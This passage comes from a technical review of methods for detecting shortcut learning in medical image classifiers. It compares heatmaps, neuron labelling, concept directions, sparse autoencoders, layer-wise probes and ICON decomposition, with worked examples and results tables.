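Only the networks in the first row had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. The researchers then computed heatmaps for every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods, including relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by that of the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the label during training, the difference between the first two rows,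 explained only 2% or 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without any watermarks.

A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier, produced similar maps. To find out how much brightness mattered, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, then trained the networks again. The retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But one version of relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark, while another version still assigned it more.

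Some of the highlighting may be correct. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when most of the dogs had one (0.85 compared with 0.90), so the watermark did affect their output. As Clark and colleagues point out, a network trained on the balanced set may also have to process the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. They tested only one common type of network, with the methods' default settings, and ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class. Maps that kept this information might separate the networks better. Still, an auditor would have learned very little from these maps about whether a classifier relied on a shortcut. In the horse case, the evidence that the classifier relied on the tag comes from cutting and pasting it.

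### OSCAR

If bright or sharp-edged objects stand out in every network's heatmaps, comparing several networks might cancel out this effect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (December 2025) describes one such method, OSCAR. It needs the network being audited, a baseline network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third network trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex.

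The software computes heatmaps for all three on the same test images, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by their average importance. Each region's median rank across the images gives one overall ranking per network. OSCAR then uses a linear formula to predict the audited network's ranking and the attribute network's ranking from the baseline's, and correlates the prediction errors e:

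ρ = corr(e of audited network, e of attribute network)

A high value means that the audited network differs from the baseline in the same regions and in the same direction as a network that recognises sex.

The researchers planted strong correlations in three collections of images. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 came from women with fluid around the lung or men without it. The correlation ρ ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and from 0.85 to 0.97 for photographs of faces, where hair colour was tied to gender. It was 0.89 for brain scans. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. A linear probe was less informative for ResNet50, one of the two network types, because it predicted sex from the X-ray activations about equally well after the most biased training (AUC 0.92) and after balanced training (0.91).

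To test whether the regions mattered, the researchers turned down the network's activations in regions associated with gender or sex and turned up activations in regions associated with the task. As a control, they shuffled the regions. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Network and images | Unaltered | OSCAR's regions | Shuffled regions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 21% | 75% | 21% |
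| InceptionV3, faces | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| ResNet50, X-rays | 26% | 30% | 21% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 35% | 33% | 26% |

The first row is good evidence that OSCAR found parts of the face that the network relied on. The second row is less certain, because results with shuffled regions varied widely (a standard deviation of 11 percentage points). On the X-rays, the change made little difference. The paper suggests this is because the fluid has no fixed location, and describes the signs of sex as spread across the image, partly through the shadow of breast tissue.

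OSCAR requires roughly aligned images, so that a given region corresponds to the same thing in each. It also lacks the main advantage of a heatmap, because the auditor has to name an attribute and have labels for it before training the third network.

### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, offers a way to remove part of an image without covering it. It cuts a standard image into 196 patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Because it can process any number of tokens, an auditor can simply leave one out. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for each token k in turn and record the loss of confidence in the correct class:

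Δₖ = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

They then compute an index by dividing the largest Δ outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the largest Δ inside the box. If the most influential background patch has a Δ of 0.12 and the most influential object patch has a Δ of 0.06, the index is 2. They treat values above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. A second index uses averages instead of maximums.

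Three transformers of the same design all correctly classified 26,317 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The index averaged 0.64 on these photographs for a network trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two that had first learned from unlabelled images in different ways. The training method therefore affected how much the networks used the background. Some high values came from watermarks, but others probably did not involve shortcuts. For the network trained with labels, "space bar" had the highest class average, at 4.99, presumably because the rest of the keyboard lies outside the box. Pucks and ping-pong balls, which are often tiny in the picture, came next.

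Kang and colleagues also compared their maps with Grad-CAM. For the network trained with labels, masking the 20 most important tokens lowered confidence by 0.20 when they used their own ranking and by 0.11 when they used Grad-CAM's. This test favours their method, which also ranks tokens by loss of confidence. The weak agreement between the two methods is more useful to know. Their maximum-based indices had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.33 on the correctly classified images, so the choice of method could change the conclusion about an image.

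For their medical example, Kang and colleagues adapted three vision transformers to classify breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms, and treated the whole breast as the relevant area. In some images the influential patches were in the breast. In others they were outside it, for instance in fatty tissue of the chest, which shows that the output for those images depended on irrelevant areas. But the paper presents only a few examples and doesn't report how common the problem was or whether that tissue predicted a mass in the training data. The relevant area was also much larger than a mass, so it would include a marker on the skin over the breast.

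Deleting one patch at a time also misses information that is present in many places, such as the signs of which hospital took an X-ray, which Zech and colleagues found across most of the image. If a pneumonia classifier relied on those signs, deleting any one patch would leave them in many others, and every patch might seem unimportant. More generally, Samek and Müller note that heatmaps don't show whether features matter individually or only in combination.

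### Brightness, ink and devices

Some shortcuts have no location. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The AUC was 0.97 on similar test images and 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the label. An ordinary heatmap can't display this shortcut, because every pixel has a brightness. The researchers separated lightness from colour in the input and measured what share of the total importance went to lightness. With four of the five methods, that share depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in altered images, but only when the network had learned to use it.

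The scanner's field strength in *SpurBreast* poses the same problem. If a network relied on field strength, its heatmap might well highlight the tumour and look reassuring. Kauffmann and colleagues learned more about their factory detector by splitting its score among frequencies as well as pixels, but this works only for a property that someone has thought to separate out.

An artifact can also overlap the evidence. Ink around a mole may touch its border, which dermatologists examine for signs of melanoma, so a heatmap that highlights the border doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the ink or the border itself. Likewise, a chest drain often lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats.

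Even a heatmap that highlights only a device or a marker doesn't show which property of that object affects the output. A metal letter on an X-ray could affect it through its shape, brightness or position. Such details can be decisive, as they were for the scale bars in Winkler and colleagues' study. An auditor has to vary the properties one at a time to find out which one matters.

Heatmaps have an advantage over concept directions when position defines the shortcut, as with the padding around the aeroplanes. A heatmap shows location, whereas a concept direction can miss the shortcut if it captures only what an object looks like. But heatmaps do not reveal every shortcut based on position. In the pictures of stars and moons, a heatmap would probably highlight the star whether the network used its shape or its position. Geirhos and colleagues distinguished the two by moving the star to another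 corner.

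## How components inside a classifier are examined

A heatmap shows where in an image to look, but not what the classifier responded to there. Examining the network's components can help identify this. Single neurons are the easiest to examine, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A concept direction can represent a feature that is spread over many neurons, but someone has to suspect the feature and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, though a second training run on the same data can produce different features.

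### Naming neurons

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a set of images through the network, pick the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If they all show a ruler, the neuron probably responds to rulers. Doing this by eye is slow because a single layer often has hundreds or thousands of neurons.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated the work. For each neuron, their software selects the most activating images and uses a form of relevance propagation to crop each one to the relevant part. It then gives the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of a ruler and the word "ruler" get similar embeddings. The software describes neuron k by the average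 embedding of its m crops, where F is the foundation model:

θₖ = (1/m) · Σᵢ F(cropᵢ)

Averaging cancels out much of the background that the crops don't share. In tests on ImageNet, 30 crops were enough for a stable average.

To search for a feature, an auditor types a word such as "watermark". The software scores each neuron by the similarity between its average embedding and the word's embedding, minus its similarity to an empty text:

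score = cos(θₖ, F("watermark")) − cos(θₖ, F(""))

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a full audit, the user writes one list of valid evidence and another of known artifacts, and each neuron gets its highest score on each list. If a neuron scores low on both, a person has to look at its images.

A neuron that responds to rulers is a concern only if it affects the diagnosis. SemanticLens therefore also uses relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the score for a class. Confirming that estimate requires intervening on the neuron or the image.

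Dreyer and colleagues examined the neurons that contributed to a standard network's "ox" class. Some responded to palm trees, carts or Indian people, which often appear in photographs of oxen. The researchers then generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When pictures contained only one of them, the network's "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from its scores for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. The neurons therefore pointed to real shortcuts, but testing the artifacts one at a time would have made them seem almost harmless.

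### An audit of a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a network they had trained to distinguish melanomas from other skin lesions in a public collection. They based the list of valid evidence on the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. That list included descriptions such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". The list of artifacts included hairs, band-aids, rulers, skin markings and reddened skin. General foundation models contain little information about skin lesions, so the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on images of such lesions.

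The audit found neurons for several valid signs. It also found neurons that responded to scale bars (neuron 403), blue band-aids (neuron 508) and red skin (neuron 272). The band-aid and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the answer "other". The scale-bar neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, they switched off the 40 neurons (out of 512 in the layer before the output) that they had labelled as responding to artifacts. In the second, they removed training images that contained the artifacts, pasted artifacts at random onto the rest, and retrained the network. Both corrections raised accuracy on test images without artifacts, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

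In the more important test, the researchers added rulers, band-aids or a reddish tint to images. Switching off the 40 neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these artifacts. For example, the tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made a large difference. Since all information about the image must pass through this layer to reach the output, the other 472 neurons must have carried most of the artifacts' effect.

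The result for the tint is also surprising. If red skin counts as evidence for "other", reddening an image should make the network more likely to classify a harmless lesion correctly, but it did the opposite. The neuron's label and its contribution to the score therefore did not predict the tint's effect. Perhaps an even tint over the whole image affects the network differently from the patches of inflamed skin that activate neuron 272.

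### Neurons with several roles

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. SemanticLens measures how polysemantic a neuron is by splitting the images that activate it most strongly into two groups and comparing the groups' embeddings. If one group shows rulers and the other shows hair, the embeddings differ and the neuron gets a high score. Dreyer and colleagues compared this and similar measures with the judgements of more than 200 online participants and found correlations above 0.74.

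A comparison of popular networks suggests that polysemantic neurons are more common in networks with few neurons per layer. Larger networks have more redundancy, with several neurons responding to much the same thing. Neurons in vision transformers were harder to interpret than those in older convolutional networks, so this kind of audit may work less well on transformers.

A network can also encode more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that it may allow large models to store spurious associations compactly. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features to encode:

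| Feature in the image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Band-aid | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A's top images would show rulers and hair, and neuron B's would show rulers and band-aids. Neither neuron alone identifies rulers, but the sum of their activations is higher for a ruler than for hair or a band-aid alone. This sum is a direction in activation space with equal weights on both neurons. It is an imperfect ruler detector, because an image with both hair and a band-aid scores as high as one with a ruler.

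### Concept directions

To fit a concept direction, researchers collect images with and without the artifact, record a layer's activations for each, and calculate a weight for every neuron. The list of weights is the direction h. They can then score any new image by multiplying its activations a by these weights and adding up the results:

s = h · a = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + …

A high score suggests the image contains the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues use the scores to help people label a dataset. They fit a first direction on a few known examples, sort the remaining images by score, and have someone check those at the top. They then refit the direction with the corrected labels and repeat the process, so the annotator checks mainly likely candidates instead of the whole archive.

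The usual way to find the weights is to train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to separate the two sets of images. But the weights that separate the sets best can be nonzero for neurons that the artifact doesn't affect. Suppose neuron 1's activation is the brightness of the skin, plus 1 if there is a ruler, and neuron 2's activation is the brightness alone. The best way to detect a ruler is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the brightness. The linear classifier's weights therefore point in the direction (1, −1), although a ruler has no effect on neuron 2.

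Pattern-based directions avoid this. They use the covariance between each neuron's activation and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a label that is simply yes or no, this equals the difference between two averages:

h = average activations with the artifact − average activations without it

In the example, if the two sets of images are equally bright on average, this gives (1, 0), which is the change a ruler causes.

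Which direction is better depends on its use. An image with brightness 2 and no ruler has activations (2, 2), and one with brightness 0 and a ruler has (1, 0). Their scores along the classifier's direction are 0 and 1, so the image with the ruler correctly ranks higher. Along the pattern-based direction the scores are 2 and 1, which is the wrong order. However, the pattern-based direction is better for removing the ruler from the second image's activations, because it can change them to (0, 0), the correct activations for a dark image without a ruler. Removing the component along the classifier's direction gives (0.5, 0.5), which removes the ruler but also makes the skin brighter. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifier-based directions for finding images with an artifact and pattern-based ones for correcting a network.

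Neither method can compensate for badly chosen examples. If most of the images with rulers also show melanomas, the difference between the averages will include signs of melanoma. An auditor should therefore choose images with and without the artifact that are as similar as possible in other respects, including the diagnosis.

### Reveal2Revise

Pahde and colleagues tested concept directions as part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding an artifact, representing it inside the network, correcting the network and testing it again. They used four medical datasets, one of heart recordings and three of images. In each image dataset, they examined real artifacts and also added an artificial one to some images of a single class.

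| Images | Number | Real artifacts | Planted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| Digestive tract | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of diseased cases |
| Chest X-rays | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |

To find artifacts, researchers grouped images by their heatmaps, as in SpRAy, or by the relevance of the neurons in an inner layer. They also grouped the neurons themselves. In a skin classifier, grouping the heatmaps revealed a black circle that always appears in the same place, but left the images with rulers scattered across the groups. Grouping images by the relevance of inner neurons put the ruler images together. Grouping the neurons revealed rulers, hair and a bluish tint.

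Each artifact was found by at least one method, but no single method found them all clearly. The extra brightness, for example, was hard to see among the groups of neurons but easy to see among the groups of heatmaps. Some methods look for unusual behaviour, so they may miss a shortcut that a network uses very often. With every method, a person has to decide whether a group represents an artifact or a rare but legitimate sign of disease.

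The researchers then compared how well concept directions and single neurons found images with a known artifact. For each artifact, they used the neuron that had worked best on a separate set of images. The directions generally ranked the images better, but their performance depended heavily on the layer. Directions fitted in later layers could detect pacemakers, while those fitted in early layers could not.

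The researchers also found errors in the existing labels by using the scores. They inspected examples with scores around the top 1% among images labelled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, and these examples did contain the ruler or pacemaker. Finding such errors also helps with behavioural tests, because subgroup comparisons depend on accurate labels.

Relevance propagation can also trace an image's score along a direction back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for the artifact instead of the diagnosis. These heatmaps marked only the edge of the black circle. The networks seem to have responded to the edge, not the dark area, so a mask based on the heatmap would have left most of the artifact in place.

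For the correction step, Pahde and colleagues used the planted artifacts and compared several methods. One continues the training with an added penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to the concept direction:

penalty = (∇ₐf · h)²

Here ∇ₐf is the change in the output for a tiny change in each activation, so the penalty is zero if a small step along h leaves the output unchanged. Another method, which needs no training, shifts the activations for every new image along h until they match the average for images without the artifact. A selective version does this only for images that meet a condition, such as a high artifact score. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network on test images without the planted artifact.

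| Correction | Skin lesions | Digestive tract | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the penalty | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Shifting the activations of every image | 82% | 83% | 72% |
| Shifting only selected images | 87% | 97% | 81% |

Shifting every image's activations lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points compared with the selective version. This suggests that the directions contained some legitimate evidence as well as the artifact, and that removing that evidence did harm.

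Before correction, the networks did much worse when the researchers added the artifact to test images from all classes. Every method improved that result, but the problem remained. With the selective shift, accuracy on images with the artifact was 92% for the digestive tract and 76% for chest X-rays, both about five points below the figures in the table. For skin lesions it was only 60%, compared with 87% without the circle. The researchers also knew exactly which images contained the artifact. With a real artifact and imperfect labels, the direction would probably be less accurate.

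### Sparse features

A concept direction requires labelled examples, so it can represent only an artifact that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features, needs no labels. *SCALE* (2026), which applies one to microscope images of cancer tissue, gives the standard version. An encoder first turns the activations x into feature values z, and a decoder then turns these back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

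z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

In that study, x has 1,536 values and z has 12,288. The W's and b's are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising the following loss over many images:

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest values, with a fixed average number per image.

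In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder could learn one feature each for rulers, hair and band-aids. It could then describe the activations (1, 1) either as a ruler or as hair plus a band-aid. If every feature has a direction of length 1, the ruler needs a value of 1.41 and the other two need values that add up to 2, so the penalty is lower for the ruler. This is usually the right choice if rulers are common and hair rarely occurs together with a band-aid, but it is wrong for an image that shows both hair and a band-aid.

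An auditor can examine each feature like a neuron, by looking at the images in which its value is highest. Each feature also has a direction in activation space, given by one column of W₂, so the auditor can subtract it from the activations. Sparse features therefore combine the main advantages of neurons and concept directions, but the auditor still has to work out what each of several thousand features means.

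Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested how well a language model can describe the features inside image models. They trained autoencoders on the activations that 909,873 CT and MRI images produced in BiomedParse, a foundation model for medical images, and DINOv3, a foundation model for images in general. For each model, they chose the 100 features whose top images were most consistent in the organs they showed. A model that reads images and text wrote a description of each feature, and a second copy of it tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with an expected 20 by guessing.

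These results are encouraging, but they come from the features most likely to make sense, and no medical expert has judged the descriptions. The images also show normal anatomy, so the study provides little evidence about features for disease. Some of the features represented the type of scan, the imaging plane or the patient's demographics, and a classifier built on these models could use any of these as a shortcut.

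Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained version of BiomedParse with random weights. These autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its activations, compared with up to 94.1% for the trained model. But classifiers using their features recognised anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers using the trained model's original activations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful.

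Other medical studies also leave many features unexplained. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) describes a system that grades prostate cancer using tissue patterns drawn by human readers. Only 69 of the system's 2,048 features are named. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, extracted 343 features from a foundation model for abdominal CT scans. Some features isolated medical devices, such as tubes and drains, or traces of earlier surgery, which the researchers note could distort predictions made from the full activations. Other features combined several findings. One was associated with 96 of the 141 later diagnoses examined, and the researchers could not fully explain what it represented.

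A feature with no clear meaning is a problem for an audit because it could be an unknown sign of disease or an unknown shortcut. Using a model to sort the features, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* does for chest X-rays, saves time but does not remove this uncertainty.

### Repeating the training

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which analyses a model of patients' medical histories rather than images, found that only 21% of the features reappeared across three training runs. Two features counted as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

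Similar directions do not guarantee similar behaviour, because two features can point the same way and be active in different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when the features are removed. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer of a network for ordinary photographs and matched each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in every other autoencoder. For each pair, Li removed one feature from the activations and recorded the change δ in the network's output, then did the same with its counterpart to get δ′. The two counted as equivalent if

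‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

Li counted two features from different autoencoders as equivalent if the difference between the changes they caused was at most half the size of the first change. The share of equivalent pairs ranged from 12% to 70% across three combinations of network, layer and number of features. It was 0% when Li used autoencoders with random directions or shuffled the pairs, so the matches were far better than chance. Li matched the features by direction, so a pair that fails the test does not prove that the other autoencoder lacks a feature with a similar effect.

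Some of this inconsistency between autoencoders may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the useful information. The unstable ones tend to be different ways of dividing the same small region of activation space. If so, two autoencoders might both capture a shortcut, one in a single feature and the other in three.

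In an audit, a missing drain feature is therefore not evidence that the network ignores drains, since training the autoencoder again might produce one. Training several autoencoders and comparing their features would be a sensible check. A separate question is whether a feature keeps its meaning when the images come from another hospital. Holland and colleagues kept their autoencoders fixed and applied them to patients from other sites. Of 4,463 associations between features and later diagnoses, drawn from scans, reports and laboratory results, 74% held up at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the associations from scans and reports held up.

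### Early and late layers

All these methods require the auditor to choose a layer. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) studied how different kinds of shortcuts show up at different depths. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax in X-rays after planting an artifact in every diseased training image. In one version the artifact was faint noise over the whole image. In two others it was a small square, placed in a fixed position in one and a random position in the other.

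The networks learned these shortcuts almost completely. On test images where the artifact was equally common in both classes, the networks trained with the noise or the fixed square flagged every diseased image that had the artifact and none of the diseased images that lacked it.

The researchers then attached a linear probe to each of a series of layers and trained it to predict the disease from that layer's activations. They measured the probe's confidence as the distance of its output f(x) from 0.5, added up over the test images:

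C = Σ |f(x) − 0.5|

Boland and colleagues measured confidence by how far outputs were from 0.5, so an output of 0.9 or 0.1 contributes 0.4 and an output of 0.5 contributes nothing. They compared each network trained on X-rays with an artifact, either noise or squares, with one trained on the same X-rays without it. With the noise, confidence was far higher than normal in the earliest layers. With the squares, the large differences appeared only in later layers. They think this is because noise consists of simple, low-level features, whereas recognising a square takes more processing. They saw similar patterns in other datasets and types of network.

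The pattern fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that only the later layers separated pacemakers well. It suggests looking for a scanner's noise in early layers and for devices or markers in later ones. But high confidence alone does not identify a shortcut, because a disease that is easy to see would also raise confidence. Boland and colleagues could attribute the difference to the artifact because they had a network trained without it, which an auditor of a finished product usually lacks.

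In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with real artifacts. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, and trained them to detect pneumothorax in NIH images. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers and then rose. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it ended up higher for those with a chest drain.

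The researchers interpret this as a sign of a localised shortcut, but the evidence is weak. The largest difference was between patients with and without the disease, which any working classifier would produce. The confidence measure also does not depend on which side of 0.5 the output is on, so the higher value for healthy patients with drains could mean either more false alarms or more confident predictions that they are healthy. The AUC differed little between patients with drains (0.840) and those without (0.812). The labels were also unreliable. Of five images that the researchers checked by eye, three had an unlabelled drain.

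They also compared two makes of scanner at a Spanish hospital. For pneumothorax, confidence rose in the early layers, as it had with the planted noise. But the test set had only four pneumothorax patients from one scanner, and that scanner's images also had a letter "R" in the corner, which would be a localised artifact. For enlarged hearts, with more than 900 positive images from each scanner, the confidence curves showed no clear sign of a shortcut. The difference between early and late layers is therefore well supported for planted artifacts, but not yet for real ones.

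## The difference between encoding a feature and relying on it

Finding that a network's activations encode a chest drain does not show that the network relies on the drain for its diagnosis. Two methods from 2026, ICON and Visual Concept Ranking, separate encoding from reliance better than linear probes do, but their developers still had to change images or training data to check the results. Another 2026 study claims that internal inspection finds shortcuts that behavioural tests cannot. Its experiments do not support this, mainly because they did not measure whether removing the suspected artifact changed a diagnosis.

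### A two-number network

Suppose a layer produces just two numbers for each chest X-ray. The number d is 1 if the lungs show disease and 0 if they don't, and s is 1 if there is a text stamp in the corner and 0 if there isn't. The rest of the network ignores s:

output = d

A linear probe for the stamp would be right every time, because it only has to copy s. But switching s between 0 and 1 never changes the output, so the network encodes the stamp without relying on it.

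A probe can also predict the stamp accurately when the layer does not encode it. Suppose the layer produces only d, and the stamp appears on 90% of the diseased images in the auditing dataset and 10% of the healthy ones. A probe that predicts a stamp whenever d is 1 will be right 90% of the time. It succeeds because the stamp and the disease are correlated in the auditing dataset, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network encodes the stamp.

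A linear probe can also miss a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the layer produces two numbers that are each +1 or −1 equally often, and the stamp is present exactly when they have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two is correlated with the stamp, so a linear probe doesn't detect it. A later layer could still recover the stamp by multiplying the two numbers.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports similar gaps in real networks. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still recover a feature after training meant to stop the network from relying on it or expressing it. In a bird photograph classifier, two methods of erasing the background from the activations could leave traces that only a nonlinear probe detected.

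### Two copies of the same information

Ablation tests reliance more directly than a probe does, because the auditor switches off a component and measures the output. But it can miss a shortcut if the network holds the same information in several places. Suppose the layer has two copies of the stamp signal, s₁ and s₂, and

output = d + max(s₁, s₂)

The table shows what happens to the X-ray of a healthy patient with a stamp in the corner.

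| Intervention | d | s₁ | s₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off s₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off s₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase the stamp from the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the stamp alone makes this patient look ill. Erasing the stamp from the image removes both copies at once, so the auditor doesn't need to know how many copies exist or where.

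Ablation can also wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on the stamp. If one component encodes both the stamp and signs of disease, switching it off may change the output only because the signs of disease are lost. Some components also affect performance for reasons nobody has identified. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes switching off each of the 144 attention heads in a CLIP model in turn. Removing a single head improved the model's results on a retrieval task by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together improved them further. An auditor who ablates a suspected stamp component should therefore compare the effect on images with and without a stamp, and ablate some other components as a control.

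### How ICON divides up a layer

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes raise false alarms because they consider one feature at a time. Its method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature explains after accounting for the diagnosis and all the other features on the auditor's list. This requires a few hundred images labelled with the diagnosis and every listed feature.

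ICON first rescales the features and activations so that each has the same spread. It then uses partial least squares, a standard statistical technique, to find a direction u in activation space and a weighted mix v of the features that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), where u and v have length 1

H is the table of activations, with one row per image, and C is the table of features, including the diagnosis. ICON subtracts from each table what this pair accounts for, then searches what remains for another pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

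For each pair, ICON calculates the share of the layer's variance that the listed features explain:

share = ‖γ‖² · Var(h) · R² / Var(H)

The values h = Hu are the images' positions along the direction, ‖γ‖² measures how strongly the layer's activations vary with h, and R² is the proportion of the variance in h that the features explain.

In the last step, ICON divides each share among the individual features. It ranks them by their weight in the mix, assigns the top feature everything it can explain alone, and assigns each of the others only what it adds to those above it. Adding up the pairs gives a percentage for each feature, and the rest counts as unexplained.

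A small example shows the strength of this rule and its main weakness. Suppose the layer has a single activation, and the two features, disease and a stamp, have a correlation of 0.8 in the auditing dataset.

| What the activation contains | Variance the stamp explains if considered alone | ICON's share for disease | ICON's share for the stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | 64% | 100% | 0% |
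| 0.6 × disease + 0.5 × stamp | 88% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5 × disease + 0.6 × stamp | 92% | 8% | 92% |

In the first row, ICON correctly does not flag the stamp, while a method that considered the stamp alone would raise a false alarm. The networks in the other two rows use the stamp to nearly the same degree, but ICON gives it 8% in one and 92% in the other because it assigns all the variance that the two features share to the stronger one. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it means that ICON can understate a real shortcut that is strongly correlated with the disease. This is less likely with an auditing dataset in which the artifact and the disease are only weakly correlated.

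### An artifact the network never learned

To test ICON on skin-cancer images, Rane and colleagues added a black circle to some of them, as if from a microscope, much as Pahde and colleagues had done. They trained ten networks, varying the share of training melanomas with the circle from 0% to 90%. They audited all ten on the same 2,459 images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the circle. As the circle became more common in training, its share of the variance that ICON could explain at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and the networks' actual benefit from it rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points of accuracy.

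To check for false alarms, they then took the network trained without the circle and audited it on nine datasets, in which the correlation between the circle and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the circle stayed below 1% in the last two layers on every dataset. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all the listed features. In a similar test with a timestamp absent from every network's training data, ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while a score based on concept directions varied from 0.5% to 11% across auditing datasets.

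The early layers encoded the circle in both the clean network and one trained with the circle on 40% of melanomas. The circle had faded by the last few layers of the clean network but remained prominent through to the output of the other. A probe applied to an early layer could not have distinguished the two networks, because it would have found the circle in both.

This is good evidence that ICON raises fewer false alarms than probes do, but the experiment has two gaps. First, Rane and colleagues assumed that the circle's true importance in the clean network was zero, because the network could not have learned to use it. They did not check this by adding the circle to individual images and measuring the change in the output. An unfamiliar object can still affect a classifier, as some of Winkler and colleagues' scale bars may have done. Second, they tested ICON's response to a learned circle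 only at a correlation of 0.30. Judging by the 8% in the made-up example, ICON might miss a learned circle at a correlation of 0.94.

The percentages also exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was still about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the other one. Some of this variance may come from features that nobody listed, and some from listed features that the network encodes nonlinearly, but ICON cannot distinguish between the two.

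### Sex, age and brain scans

In a more realistic application, Rane and colleagues trained a network to tell from brain scans whether middle-aged and older people drank heavily at least once a week or never did. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using ICON, they found that sex explained more of the output than any other feature on the list, and that drinking explained almost nothing once they accounted for sex.

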